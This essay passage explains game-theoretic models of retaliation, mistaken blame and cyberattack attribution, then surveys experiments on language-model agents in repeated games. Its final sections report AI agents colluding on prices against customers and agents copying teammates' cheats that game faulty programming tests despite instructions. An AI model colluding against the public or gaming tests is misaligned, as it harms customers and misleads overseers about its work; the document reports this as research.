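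Peace then lasts ten weekends on average, followed by two of punishment, and each shop averages 2.67. Both shops know during those two weekends that nobody attacked, but they must still punish each other, because if they excused outages, either could attack without being punished. Generous tit for tat limits the damage from error by forgiving some offences completely, whereas Green and Porter's firms punish every offence, but only for a fixed time.

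This works because the list of outages is public. Both shops see the same entry and know that the other has seen it, so they start and stop punishing together. Each attacks because it expects the other to attack.

Now suppose each shop sees only its own outages. If Birch's site goes down while Birch believes Alder is following the rule, Birch should conclude that the outage was a fault. Alder doesn't know about the outage and will hold back next weekend, so punishing it would start a needless fight. But if Birch never punishes, Alder can attack freely. If Birch does punish, Alder sees an unprovoked attack and begins its own punishment phase just as Birch's is ending. Private observations therefore give the shops less reason to punish and make it harder for them to stop. A shared record of outages would help even if it were no more accurate than what each shop sees for itself.

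### Why a spiral of conflict may end

In *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), mistaken blame starts a conflict that eventually ends without outside help. The model has two groups, each either normal or permanently hostile. Normal groups prefer peace as long as the other side is peaceful too, even in a single encounter, so they don't need threats to keep them from attacking. They return harm because they fear that the other side is hostile.

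The groups take turns. Each generation responds to the other group's last act and then makes its own move, to which the other group's next generation responds. A peaceful act sometimes looks hostile, but a hostile act never looks peaceful. Each generation sees only the most recent act and knows nothing about how the conflict began.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other group is permanently hostile, and a 5% chance that a peaceful act looks hostile. Out of 100 cases, permanent hostility accounts for 10 acts that look hostile, and misperception accounts for 5% of the other 90, or 4.5. So when a generation first sees an act that looks hostile, the chance that the other group is permanently hostile rises to 10/14.5, or 69%. That generation responds with hostility and its opponents do the same, which starts a spiral.

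A later generation that sees a hostile act must consider that the mistake could have happened at any earlier step. After *t* steps, the chance of at least one misperception is 1 − 0.95^*t*, so the chance that the other group is permanently hostile is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.95^*t*)).

| Steps in which a mistake could have started the conflict | Chance that the other group is hostile |
|---|---|
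| 1 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 53.3% |
| 3 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 32.9% |
| 6 | 29.5% |

The longer a conflict could have been going on by mistake, the less a group can learn about the other from a hostile act. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, mutual hostility is worth 2, and being the only peaceful side is worth 0. A peaceful gesture is worth trying if the chance of hostility is below 29.8%. The sixth generation makes a peaceful gesture regardless of what it has seen. If the other group is normal and reads the gesture correctly, peace returns until the next misperception, and the count begins again.

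Making errors rarer does not necessarily reduce conflict. If only 1% of peaceful acts look hostile, an act that looks hostile is more alarming, and with the same payoffs the groups wait 26 steps before trying peace, so spirals start less often but last longer. In both cases, normal groups make a hostile move about 12% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show in their 2024 chapter that the share of time in conflict stays above some positive level however rare misperceptions become.

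The chapter also considers groups that remember everything they have seen. If misperceptions are public, two normal groups eventually settle into peace, because a group that sees its own act misread can excuse the hostile response and keep trying. If misperceptions are private and rare enough, a single one at the start can trap two normal groups in conflict permanently. The group that misread the first act becomes suspicious, and later hostility doesn't change its mind, because by then it expects hostility from normal and hostile groups alike. The groups in the 2014 model can try peace again because they forget how the conflict began.

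Acemoglu and Wolitzky see such a cycle in Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars from 1851. The last and worst, which began in 1948, led to a power-sharing agreement in 1957 that hard-liners such as the Conservative politician Laureano Gómez helped arrange. That fits the model's claim that a conflict can end without either side softening. But sharing power also reduced each party's fear that the other would shut it out of government for good, so the parties may have made peace because their situation had changed. The model does not require such a change for a conflict to end.

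## What happens when a victim cannot be sure who attacked?

A victim that cannot be sure who attacked retaliates less often and sometimes hits the wrong party. Both weaken its rivals' reasons to hold back. Aggression also spreads, because when one rival becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at less risk.

A victim can blame the wrong party only if more than one party could have attacked, so Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender with several possible attackers in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the same problem arises when any of several insurgent factions could have carried out an attack.

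### The order of moves

First, at most one attacker, selected by chance, gets an opportunity to attack. That attacker knows what a successful attack would be worth to it, and either attacks or holds back. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it knows about the incident, such as which systems were hit, where the servers are and how the code is written. The signal may point to the culprit or to someone else, or it may suggest that nothing unusual happened. Finally, the defender chooses whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

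The target of retaliation loses 1, whether or not it is guilty. An attacker gains *x* from attacking. The defender loses *K* when attacked and regains *y* by retaliating against the culprit, perhaps because this stops an attack in progress or satisfies a desire for revenge. If the defender retaliates against an innocent party, it gets *y* − 1, which is a loss. *K* is larger than *y*, so the defender would always rather not be attacked.

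Suppose that, after seeing the signal, the defender assigns probability *β* to a suspect's guilt. Retaliating against that suspect is worth *y* − (1 − *β*) on average, so the defender retaliates if *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 1/4, the defender must be more than 75% sure.

An attacker compares *x* with how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation. If it faces a 70% risk after attacking and a 20% risk after holding back, it attacks when *x* is above 0.5.

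In equilibrium, each attacker's choice is the best response to the defender's retaliation, and the defender's beliefs match how often each attacker really attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists.

### How one attacker shelters another

Suppose Birch is the defender and the suspects are Alder and Cedar. Alder attacks on 9% of weekends and Cedar on 1%, never both at once. Birch notices every attack and has no false alarms. The evidence points to Alder in 80% of Alder's attacks and 30% of Cedar's. In all other attacks, it points to Cedar.

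Over 1,000 weekends Alder attacks 90 times, and the evidence points to Alder in 72 of those cases. Cedar attacks 10 times, and the evidence wrongly points to Alder in 3. When the evidence points to Alder, Birch is therefore right to blame Alder in 72 cases out of 75, or 96%.

Evidence that points to Cedar is much less reliable. It appears after 18 of Alder's attacks and only 7 of Cedar's, so Cedar is guilty in 28% of these cases. If Birch has to be more than 75% sure before retaliating, it never retaliates against Cedar, even though the evidence correctly points to Cedar in seven of its ten attacks.

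Cedar can exploit this by attacking more. If it also attacks on 9% of weekends, 27 of its attacks look like Alder's, and blaming Alder is right in only 72 cases out of 99, or 73%. That is below Birch's threshold, so Birch stops retaliating when the evidence points to Alder. Now Alder has a reason to attack more too. Here are the results if it doubles its rate:

| Alder's attack rate | Cedar's attack rate | Chance that Alder is guilty when the evidence points to Alder | Chance that Cedar is guilty when the evidence points to Cedar |
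|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 96% | 28% |
| 9% | 9% | 73% | 78% |
| 18% | 9% | 84% | 64% |

In the last row, Birch can punish Alder again but can no longer punish Cedar, which gives Cedar another reason to attack. These rates only illustrate the direction of the incentives and are not an equilibrium. In the full model, the values of attacking and retaliating vary from case to case, so both sides adjust gradually.

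Baliga and colleagues prove the general result that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, because it gains more from attacks or has less to fear from retaliation, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. This happens even though no attacker cares directly what the others do.

When Alder attacks more, Birch has more attacks to misjudge, so Cedar may suffer more mistaken retaliation in total. But this doesn't restrain Cedar, because holding back wouldn't prevent Alder's attacks. Only the extra risk from Cedar's own attacks affects its choice.

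Aggression can spread only so far because suspicion is relative. If Alder and Cedar both double their attacks, each is as suspect as before, so neither escapes blame just because everyone is attacking more. Models of crime waves often have both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium because a surge of crime can overwhelm the police, but more attacks don't exhaust suspicion in the same way.

### Which improvements in attribution help?

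The model separates misattribution from two kinds of misperception: false alarms, and detection failures, in which the defender misses a real attack.

In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in its networks while the country was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

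Correcting such errors doesn't always reduce attacks:

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never more, often fewer |
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying the culprit | Never more, often fewer |
| Detecting more attacks while identifying culprits as well as before | Never more, often fewer |
| Missing attacks that it would have noticed but could not have pinned on the culprit firmly enough to retaliate | Never more, often fewer |
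| Detecting more attacks whose culprits are especially hard to identify | Can be more |
| Refining evidence that was already strong enough to cause retaliation | Can be more |

A defender could benefit from missing an attack that it can't punish, because noticing the attack makes other attacks harder to attribute. If the United States can't tell teenagers from Iraqi agents, it may leave a real Iraqi attack unanswered. This argument covers only deterrence, though. A victim that notices an intrusion can also repair the weakness that let the intruder in.

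Baliga and colleagues use an invented example to show how better detection can backfire. Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but only Saudi attacks ever produce evidence that points to Saudi Arabia. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. It can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, which weakens the evidence against Israel as well. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran's confidence that Israel attacked falls from 76% to 67%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

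More precise evidence can backfire even with a single suspect. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea when it is more than 50% sure. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears in three quarters of North Korean attacks, and in one quarter of cases when there was no attack. If North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities, the traffic leaves the United States exactly 50% sure:

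0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25.

This is the equilibrium because the United States would always retaliate after such traffic if North Korea attacked more often, so attacking wouldn't be worthwhile, and would never retaliate if North Korea attacked less often.

Now American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean attackers use. They find it in a quarter of attacks, all of which they would previously have recognised only by the traffic. Traffic without the code therefore becomes weaker evidence against North Korea. At the old attack rate, the chance of guilt in those cases is only 40%. The United States becomes more reluctant to retaliate, and North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

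Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is. An improvement they didn't know about could only help the defender. Better evidence also makes retaliation more accurate at any given rate of attack, so a defender may be better off overall even if it suffers more attacks.

### Why a promise to punish everything fails

A defender that hesitates to retaliate can commit itself in advance, for instance through standing orders to its military. In the model, the best commitment always reduces attacks or leaves them unchanged, but it doesn't mean retaliating more after every signal.

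In one example, a single attacker gets an opportunity to attack half the time. The evidence against it can be strong, ambiguous or absent. Strong evidence appears after half of all attacks and in a sixth of cases without an attack. Ambiguous evidence appears in a third of cases whether or not there was an attack. The attacker's gain from attacking is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1.

Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after both strong and ambiguous evidence. Attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by only

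(1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6,

so it attacks at every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. Attacking then raises the risk by 1/4, which is just enough to restrain the attacker when its gain is low, and it attacks at half of its opportunities.

Retaliating after ambiguous evidence achieved nothing here, because agents that held back were just as likely to face such retaliation as agents that attacked. It also becomes less justified as deterrence improves. Once attacks fall by half, the chance that ambiguous evidence reflects a real attack drops from 50% to 25%, so more of the retaliation would respond to false alarms.

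Some American writers have proposed holding governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, which would mean retaliating on evidence as weak as the location of a server. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommend hitting back harder when the culprit is clear and committing to hold back when it is not. They would also direct threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, even if others attack more. An adversary is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or it has much to lose from retaliation. When these adversaries attack less, there are fewer likely suspects for the remaining attacks, which makes those attacks easier to attribute.

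The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve, because only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. The model supports part of this argument, since a defender that is more willing to retaliate suffers fewer attacks from everyone. But the model assumes that retaliating against a known culprit is worthwhile. If governments lack the will to retaliate even when they know who attacked, better evidence won't help them much.

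A bigger limitation for the study of reciprocity is that the game ends after one act of retaliation, so the innocent party never hits back. In their essay, Baliga and colleagues imagine what could follow. Iran steals plans for a fighter jet, but the United States blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks. China regards the accusation as a pretext and attacks Washington's electricity grid, killing several people. The US president then orders a missile strike that kills two dozen Chinese programmers.

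Their academic paper suggests that uncertainty might also stop such a chain, because a victim of mistaken retaliation may not hit back if it can't tell who hit it. This is a proposal for further research, not a result of the model. It also wouldn't help in the imagined crisis, because the Americans told the Chinese that the United States was responsible.

### Can a defender deter by announcing its strength?

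A rival may be unsure how hard the defender can hit back. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, examine whether telling the rival would help the defender. An army can parade its missiles, but many cyber weapons rely on a software flaw that users haven't discovered. If a defender demonstrates such a weapon, the other side can repair the flaw. The defender can therefore only make claims that nobody can check, which game theorists call cheap talk.

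Their model has one attacker and one defender, whose ability to retaliate is either high or low. Only the defender knows which. It claims to be strong or weak, the attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate.

Complete honesty is never an equilibrium. If the attacker believed every claim, a weak defender would in some cases gain by claiming to be strong, and in others a strong one would gain by claiming to be weak. An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), describes a partly honest equilibrium in which a strong defender always says it is strong, while a weak one sometimes bluffs and sometimes admits its weakness. Such claims can lead to fewer attacks than when the attacker ignores them.

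In this equilibrium, though, the attacker attacks more often after a claim of strength than after an admission of weakness. A defender that claims strength retaliates regardless of the evidence, so the attacker would suffer even if it held back. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only after evidence of an attack, and then only some of the time. This gives the attacker a better reason to hold back, even though the weaker defender can do less damage.

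Welburn and colleagues also find cases in which the defender benefits from luring the attacker into attacking more. Mistaken retaliation hurts the defender, and it is less likely when attacks are more frequent. The result depends on the assumption that correct retaliation makes up for part of the damage, so it is a weak reason to invite attacks in practice.

### False flags and those who profit from a quarrel

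An attacker can also create misleading evidence. Suppose Cedar goes back to attacking on 1% of weekends but disguises its attacks so well that 80% of them point to Alder, the same share as for Alder's own. The evidence then can't help Birch tell which of them attacked. Cedar's disguise works because Alder attacks nine times as often, so Birch would still be right 90% of the time if it blamed Alder.

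Baliga and colleagues extend their model to include an attacker that can imitate others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate rivals that attack often or whose style is easy to copy. Less obviously, it also prefers rivals whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is usually reliable and the defender is therefore more likely to believe fake evidence against them.

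The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, fits this pattern. On 9 February, during the opening ceremony, malware called Olympic Destroyer deleted data from thousands of computers that supported the Games. Investigators found North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it had a reputation for cyberattacks, including one on Sony Pictures.

American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible. In October 2020 a grand jury indicted six officers of its Unit 74455, some of them for developing parts of the software or preparing the operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, the attack followed a ban on Russian athletes competing under their national flag, imposed for state-sponsored doping.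 The department notes that the charges are accusations. Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed the GRU, with high confidence.

In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, Demers called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed false flag and credited cybersecurity researchers with attributing the attack. The Washington Post had reported US officials' suspicion of Russia on 24 February 2018, about two weeks after the ceremony, but the charges took more than two and a half years. A victim that felt it had to respond within days would have had much less evidence. Failed false flags are the ones that become well documented, so this case can't show how often false flags succeed.

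The possibility of a false flag can also protect a guilty attacker. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a worldwide infiltration of government and commercial networks that originated in China. They suspected the Chinese government, but could not rule out that another state was working from inside China to mislead them. The US government appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate.

The GRU may only have wanted to avoid blame, but other third parties may want the victim to retaliate against somebody else. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga points out that anyone hoping for a war between the United States and China has good reason to make a hack look Chinese.

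The main model leaves out this motive because its attackers care only about their own gains and punishment. A provocateur is rewarded when the defender retaliates against someone else. Suppose Cedar would gain 0.5 from a fight between Birch and Alder, and Birch always retaliates when the evidence points to Alder. With a disguise that works 80% of the time, Cedar can expect to gain 0.4 from the fight, even if the attack itself brings it nothing. If Birch retaliated only half the time, this would fall to 0.2. A threat that restrains Alder can therefore encourage Cedar, especially when retaliation is automatic.

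### When nobody can recognise anybody

Sometimes a victim can't even list the suspects. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a group can sustain restraint even when its members know only what has happened to them personally. In the paper's model, members play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner each round, without knowing who the partner is or what happens in other pairs.

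*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes a strategy in which each member cooperates until it experiences a defection, its own or its partner's, and defects against everyone from then on. Most of those it punishes are innocent, but they start defecting too, then so do their partners, and eventually the harm reaches the original offender. If members are patient enough, fear of this outweighs the gain from a single defection.

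However, cooperation under this rule is extremely fragile. After one defection, two members defect in the next round, and the number of defectors can then double each round until they start meeting one another. In a group of 1,024, a single accident could make everyone defect within ten rounds, and the rule has no way to restore cooperation.

The victim may also not want to take part in the punishment. If it has just seen the first defection, it can slow the spread of defection by continuing to cooperate. Kandori's strategy overcomes this reluctance only if a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, and in a large group that loss has to be implausibly large.

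Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment temporary. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all return to cooperation. With a one-in-ten chance of this amnesty, a defection leads to nine rounds of punishment on average. The punishment has to last long enough to deter the first defection, but not so long that victims would rather limit the damage than join the punishment. Players who are patient enough can meet both conditions whatever the payoffs of their Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation then survives small, independent errors. Ellison also described a version without the random number, but errors eventually destroy cooperation in it.

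Amnesties work because everyone expects the others to cooperate afterwards. That expectation fails if some members might be permanent defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that cooperation in the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma is impossible under fairly general conditions when the number of such members is uncertain. A player who has met many defectors may think the group is full of them and see no point in cooperating again.

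Even limited information about individuals can help sustain cooperation. Kandori found that a group can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members by using labels, such as reputations, memberships or licences, that are updated according to conduct. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows that cooperation can survive a small share of players who never change their behaviour, if each player sees a few of a partner's past actions towards others.

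Records of past behavior have to be hard to manipulate if they are to sustain restraint. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) models anonymous players who can add or remove entries in their own records, and finds that players who expect to stay in the game long enough almost never cooperate. In the ordinary repeated game, by contrast, a longer future makes restraint easier to sustain.

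## Do AI agents return restraint for restraint in repeated games?

Some AI agents return restraint for restraint and others don't, and changing the layout of a model's instructions can make a cooperative model mostly defect. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated anywhere from almost never to almost always. Several models retaliate after a defection, but very few experiments show how they respond when the defection was accidental or didn't actually happen.

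The theory in the last two sections assumes that players follow a fixed rule or work out their best reply. A language model has no built-in rule for these games. Researchers give it written instructions, called a prompt, that describe the payoffs and list the earlier rounds, and then ask it for its next move.

### Do agents hold back more when another meeting is likely?

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models repeat an experiment that had earlier tested people. A lone defector got 100 points and its victim 10. Mutual cooperation brought 65 each and mutual defection 35. The prompt stated the chance of another round, which was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. With these payoffs, steady mutual restraint can pay only if the continuation probability is at least

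(100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54,

and tit for tat needs about 0.64. Selfish players could therefore sustain it at 3/4 but not at 1/2. These are the rates of cooperation:

| Player | No chance of another round | 1/2 | 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| All six models | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% |
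| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

People cooperated more as another round became more likely, but the models' behavior barely changed when that probability rose from 1/2 to 3/4, the range where the incentive changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated even when the prompt ruled out another round, which looks more like restraint on principle than reciprocity. Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Of these, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated nearly two thirds of the time.

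The prompt's wording explains part of this. A game with a zero chance of continuing lasts exactly one round, but when the prompt said so directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated only 37.5% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suspect that any mention of a possible future leads to cooperation, whatever the stated probability.

### Do they retaliate, and do they forgive?

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell generous partners from extortionate ones. Five small open-weight models played 30-round games against programmed partners, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Like generous tit for tat, the generous partners opened with cooperation, always returned it, and forgave 8% to 36% of defections. The extortionate partners opened with defection, never forgave the model's defections, and cooperated only 54% to 86% of the time after it cooperated.

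Three of the models were reasoning models, and the other two had only the standard training to follow instructions. The first column of figures below shows how much more each model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The second shows how much less it cooperated after a partner betrayed it than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop after betrayal |
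|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 points | 93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 points | 47 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 points | 9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 7 points | 14 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | −12 points | −28 points |

Qwen clearly retaliated, but Llama cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortionate partners than with generous ones. Jung and colleagues call Llama's behavior "passive compliance" and warn that it invites exploitation.

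But complying wasn't necessarily a poor choice in these games. The partners' published probabilities imply that a model that always cooperated with the harsher extortionist would average about 1.9 points a round, while the extortionist got 3.7. Steady retaliation would leave both with about 1, and the reasoning models' games with extortionists ended up close to that. Retaliation helps when it changes the other side's behaviour or deters later rivals, but it could do neither here because these partners were fixed programs.

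Qwen's written reasoning shows why it sometimes defected when cooperation would have served it better. In several rounds it estimated the chance *p* that its partner would cooperate, then compared 3*p* points for cooperating with 4*p* + 1 for defecting. Defecting scores higher at any *p*, but this comparison covers only a single round and ignores how a move affects later rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, the gap in Qwen's treatment of generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder hardly affected Llama, the only other model they tried it on.

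Reading a partner correctly can also lead to exploitation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a model's reasoning sentence by sentence in 30-round games whose length the model doesn't know. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model's chance of defecting rose sharply once it became confident that the partner always cooperated. The theory predicts that a selfish player will defect against a partner that never retaliates.

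There is less evidence on forgiveness. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a model played against a partner that defected at random. The model tended to cooperate if the partner happened to start by cooperating, but if the partner started by defecting, the model did not easily forgive and defected more often for the rest of the game. When the partner defected more than about 40% of the time, the model settled into constant defection. A player who can't see intentions can't tell rare random defections from accidents, so an accident in the first few rounds may do more lasting damage than a later one.

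Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a program to recognise four strategies in ten-round games. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (47%) and GPT-4o (34%). Tit for tat was most common for Mistral Large (30%), and constant cooperation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32%). If the labels are right, Llama and GPT-4o favour a strategy that nobody seemed to use in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment with people. But when two agents cooperate throughout, their play fits three of the four strategies equally well, because those three differ only in how they respond to a defection.

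### What happens when a move goes wrong?

Few experiments add accidents or false reports to language models' games, even though errors determine which strategies can survive. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) is a partial exception. Models wrote strategies in plain language, which were converted into computer programs that played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite. This tests the rules that models write in advance, but not how an agent reacts mid-game to an unexpected defection.

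Models' own play is also somewhat irregular. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures how often each model departs from the standard strategy that best fits its play. The rate was about 7% of rounds for Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B, 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano.

The study treats these departures as errors of execution. If they are, they would reduce restraint even between players using a forgiving strategy. Two players using generous tit for tat, who forgive one defection in three, hold back 97% of the time at a 1% error rate. By the same formula, they would hold back 84% of the time at a 7% error rate and 66% at 21%. But a model that departs from a textbook strategy may be following some other rule rather than making a mistake, and its partner could then learn to predict it.

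An easy, direct test would be to let two agents cooperate for ten rounds, show one of them a defection that the other never made, and count the rounds until both cooperate again. Repeating the test with a real but accidental defection would show whether the agent at fault accepts the punishment, as contrite tit for tat requires.

### Can gossip restrain agents that never meet again?

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot retaliate directly, because no two of them meet more than once. They play a donation game, in which the donor can give up an amount *c* to give the other agent a larger benefit *b*. Agents alternate between the donor and recipient roles. Any restraint has to come from indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps those who have helped others.

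Suppose everyone refuses to help an agent known to have refused someone else. A donor that gives loses *c* now and gains *b* in the next round, when it is the recipient. A donor that refuses keeps *c* but forfeits the help. If *γ* is the weight that the agent puts on the next round's payoff, giving is worthwhile when

*γ* × *b* ≥ *c*, which means *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

This works only if others find out about the refusal. Without messages, only the recipient knows, and a selfish donor should always refuse. In the gossip condition, the recipient posts a public comment on the donor's conduct, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told the agents to pursue their own long-term gain, with a *γ* of 0.99. These are the shares of donors that gave:

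| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised giving in all eight models, although the three lowest results varied widely between the five runs. Reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip, when they knew how many rounds the game would last. They also gave more as *γ* rose, so they responded to the weight of the future, unlike the models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Each donor made just four decisions, so the games don't show whether giving would continue through a long series of misunderstandings.

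Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in single encounters with strangers. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who had a good public score than with those who had a bad one. The difference was 37 points for the two standard models. Reasoning models also cooperated 12 points more often when told that others would see their choice.

Zhu and colleagues also tested false reports, so their experiment comes closest to testing mistaken blame. They added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars, because the ordinary agents compared public comments with their own experience and gave less to proven defectors. Some innocent agents may still have lost help because of a lie, which the average would not show.

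Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or 0, unless they told the agents which digit meant approval. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full comments. Unlike a comment, a single digit can't convey what the donor did or why the recipient objects to it.

### Why did identical agents all defect at once?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Anthropic mentions this in a single sentence and doesn't report the number of rounds or how often this happened, so it is only an illustration.

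No agent was retaliating in that round, because none had yet seen another defect. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model with similar prompts tend to make the same choice. The threat of retaliation deters an agent that expects to defect alone and be punished later. If every copy defects at the same time, none gets the payoff for defecting alone.

Copies of the same model can choose differently when they have different information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents the same record, and they crowded into the same option. When each agent also received a different private number, the average number of jobs completed, out of eight, rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine agents the same number did not have this effect. A third model chose the same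 option every time, whatever numbers it received. The task was to share out work, so it is uncertain whether private numbers would also prevent agents from defecting at the same time.

### When restraint harms the customers

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market as rival sellers. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

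Here, holding back means not undercutting a rival. Suppose Alder and Birch buy garden chairs at 10, and 100 customers each weekend buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. At a price of 14, each shop earns 50 × 4 = 200. If Alder cuts its price to 13, it sells all 100 chairs and earns 300. But Birch sees the new price and matches it the next weekend, and from then on each earns 150. Alder has gained 100 once and loses 50 on every later weekend, so the cut doesn't pay if

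50 × *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 100, which means *w* ≥ 2/3.

A public board makes the cut even less attractive, because rivals' software can match the price within minutes, before Alder has sold many chairs. Everyone also sees the same price on the board, so nobody retaliates over a cut that never happened.

For the sellers, this is successful reciprocity. But the customers pay 1,400 in total, when full competition would bring the bill close to 1,000, and the game gives them no way to punish anyone. A truce in the trenches, by contrast, spared the men on both sides. Whether restraint is desirable depends on who would have benefited from the "harm" that the rivals withhold, and here the public would have benefited.

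The sign of collusion is prices above cost that no seller tries to undercut. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition between sellers with equal costs also leads to equal prices, near 10.

### Copying a defection is not the same as punishing it

In a two-player game, an agent that punishes defection by tit for tat looks the same as one that merely copies the other player's bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a setting in which the two behave differently.

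Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only cheating code could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. This was imitation rather than retaliation, because the teammate had not harmed them and their cheating did not harm the teammate.

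Agents copied cheats partly because the system had accepted them, which agents often cited as permission. But even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. The cheat also showed them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

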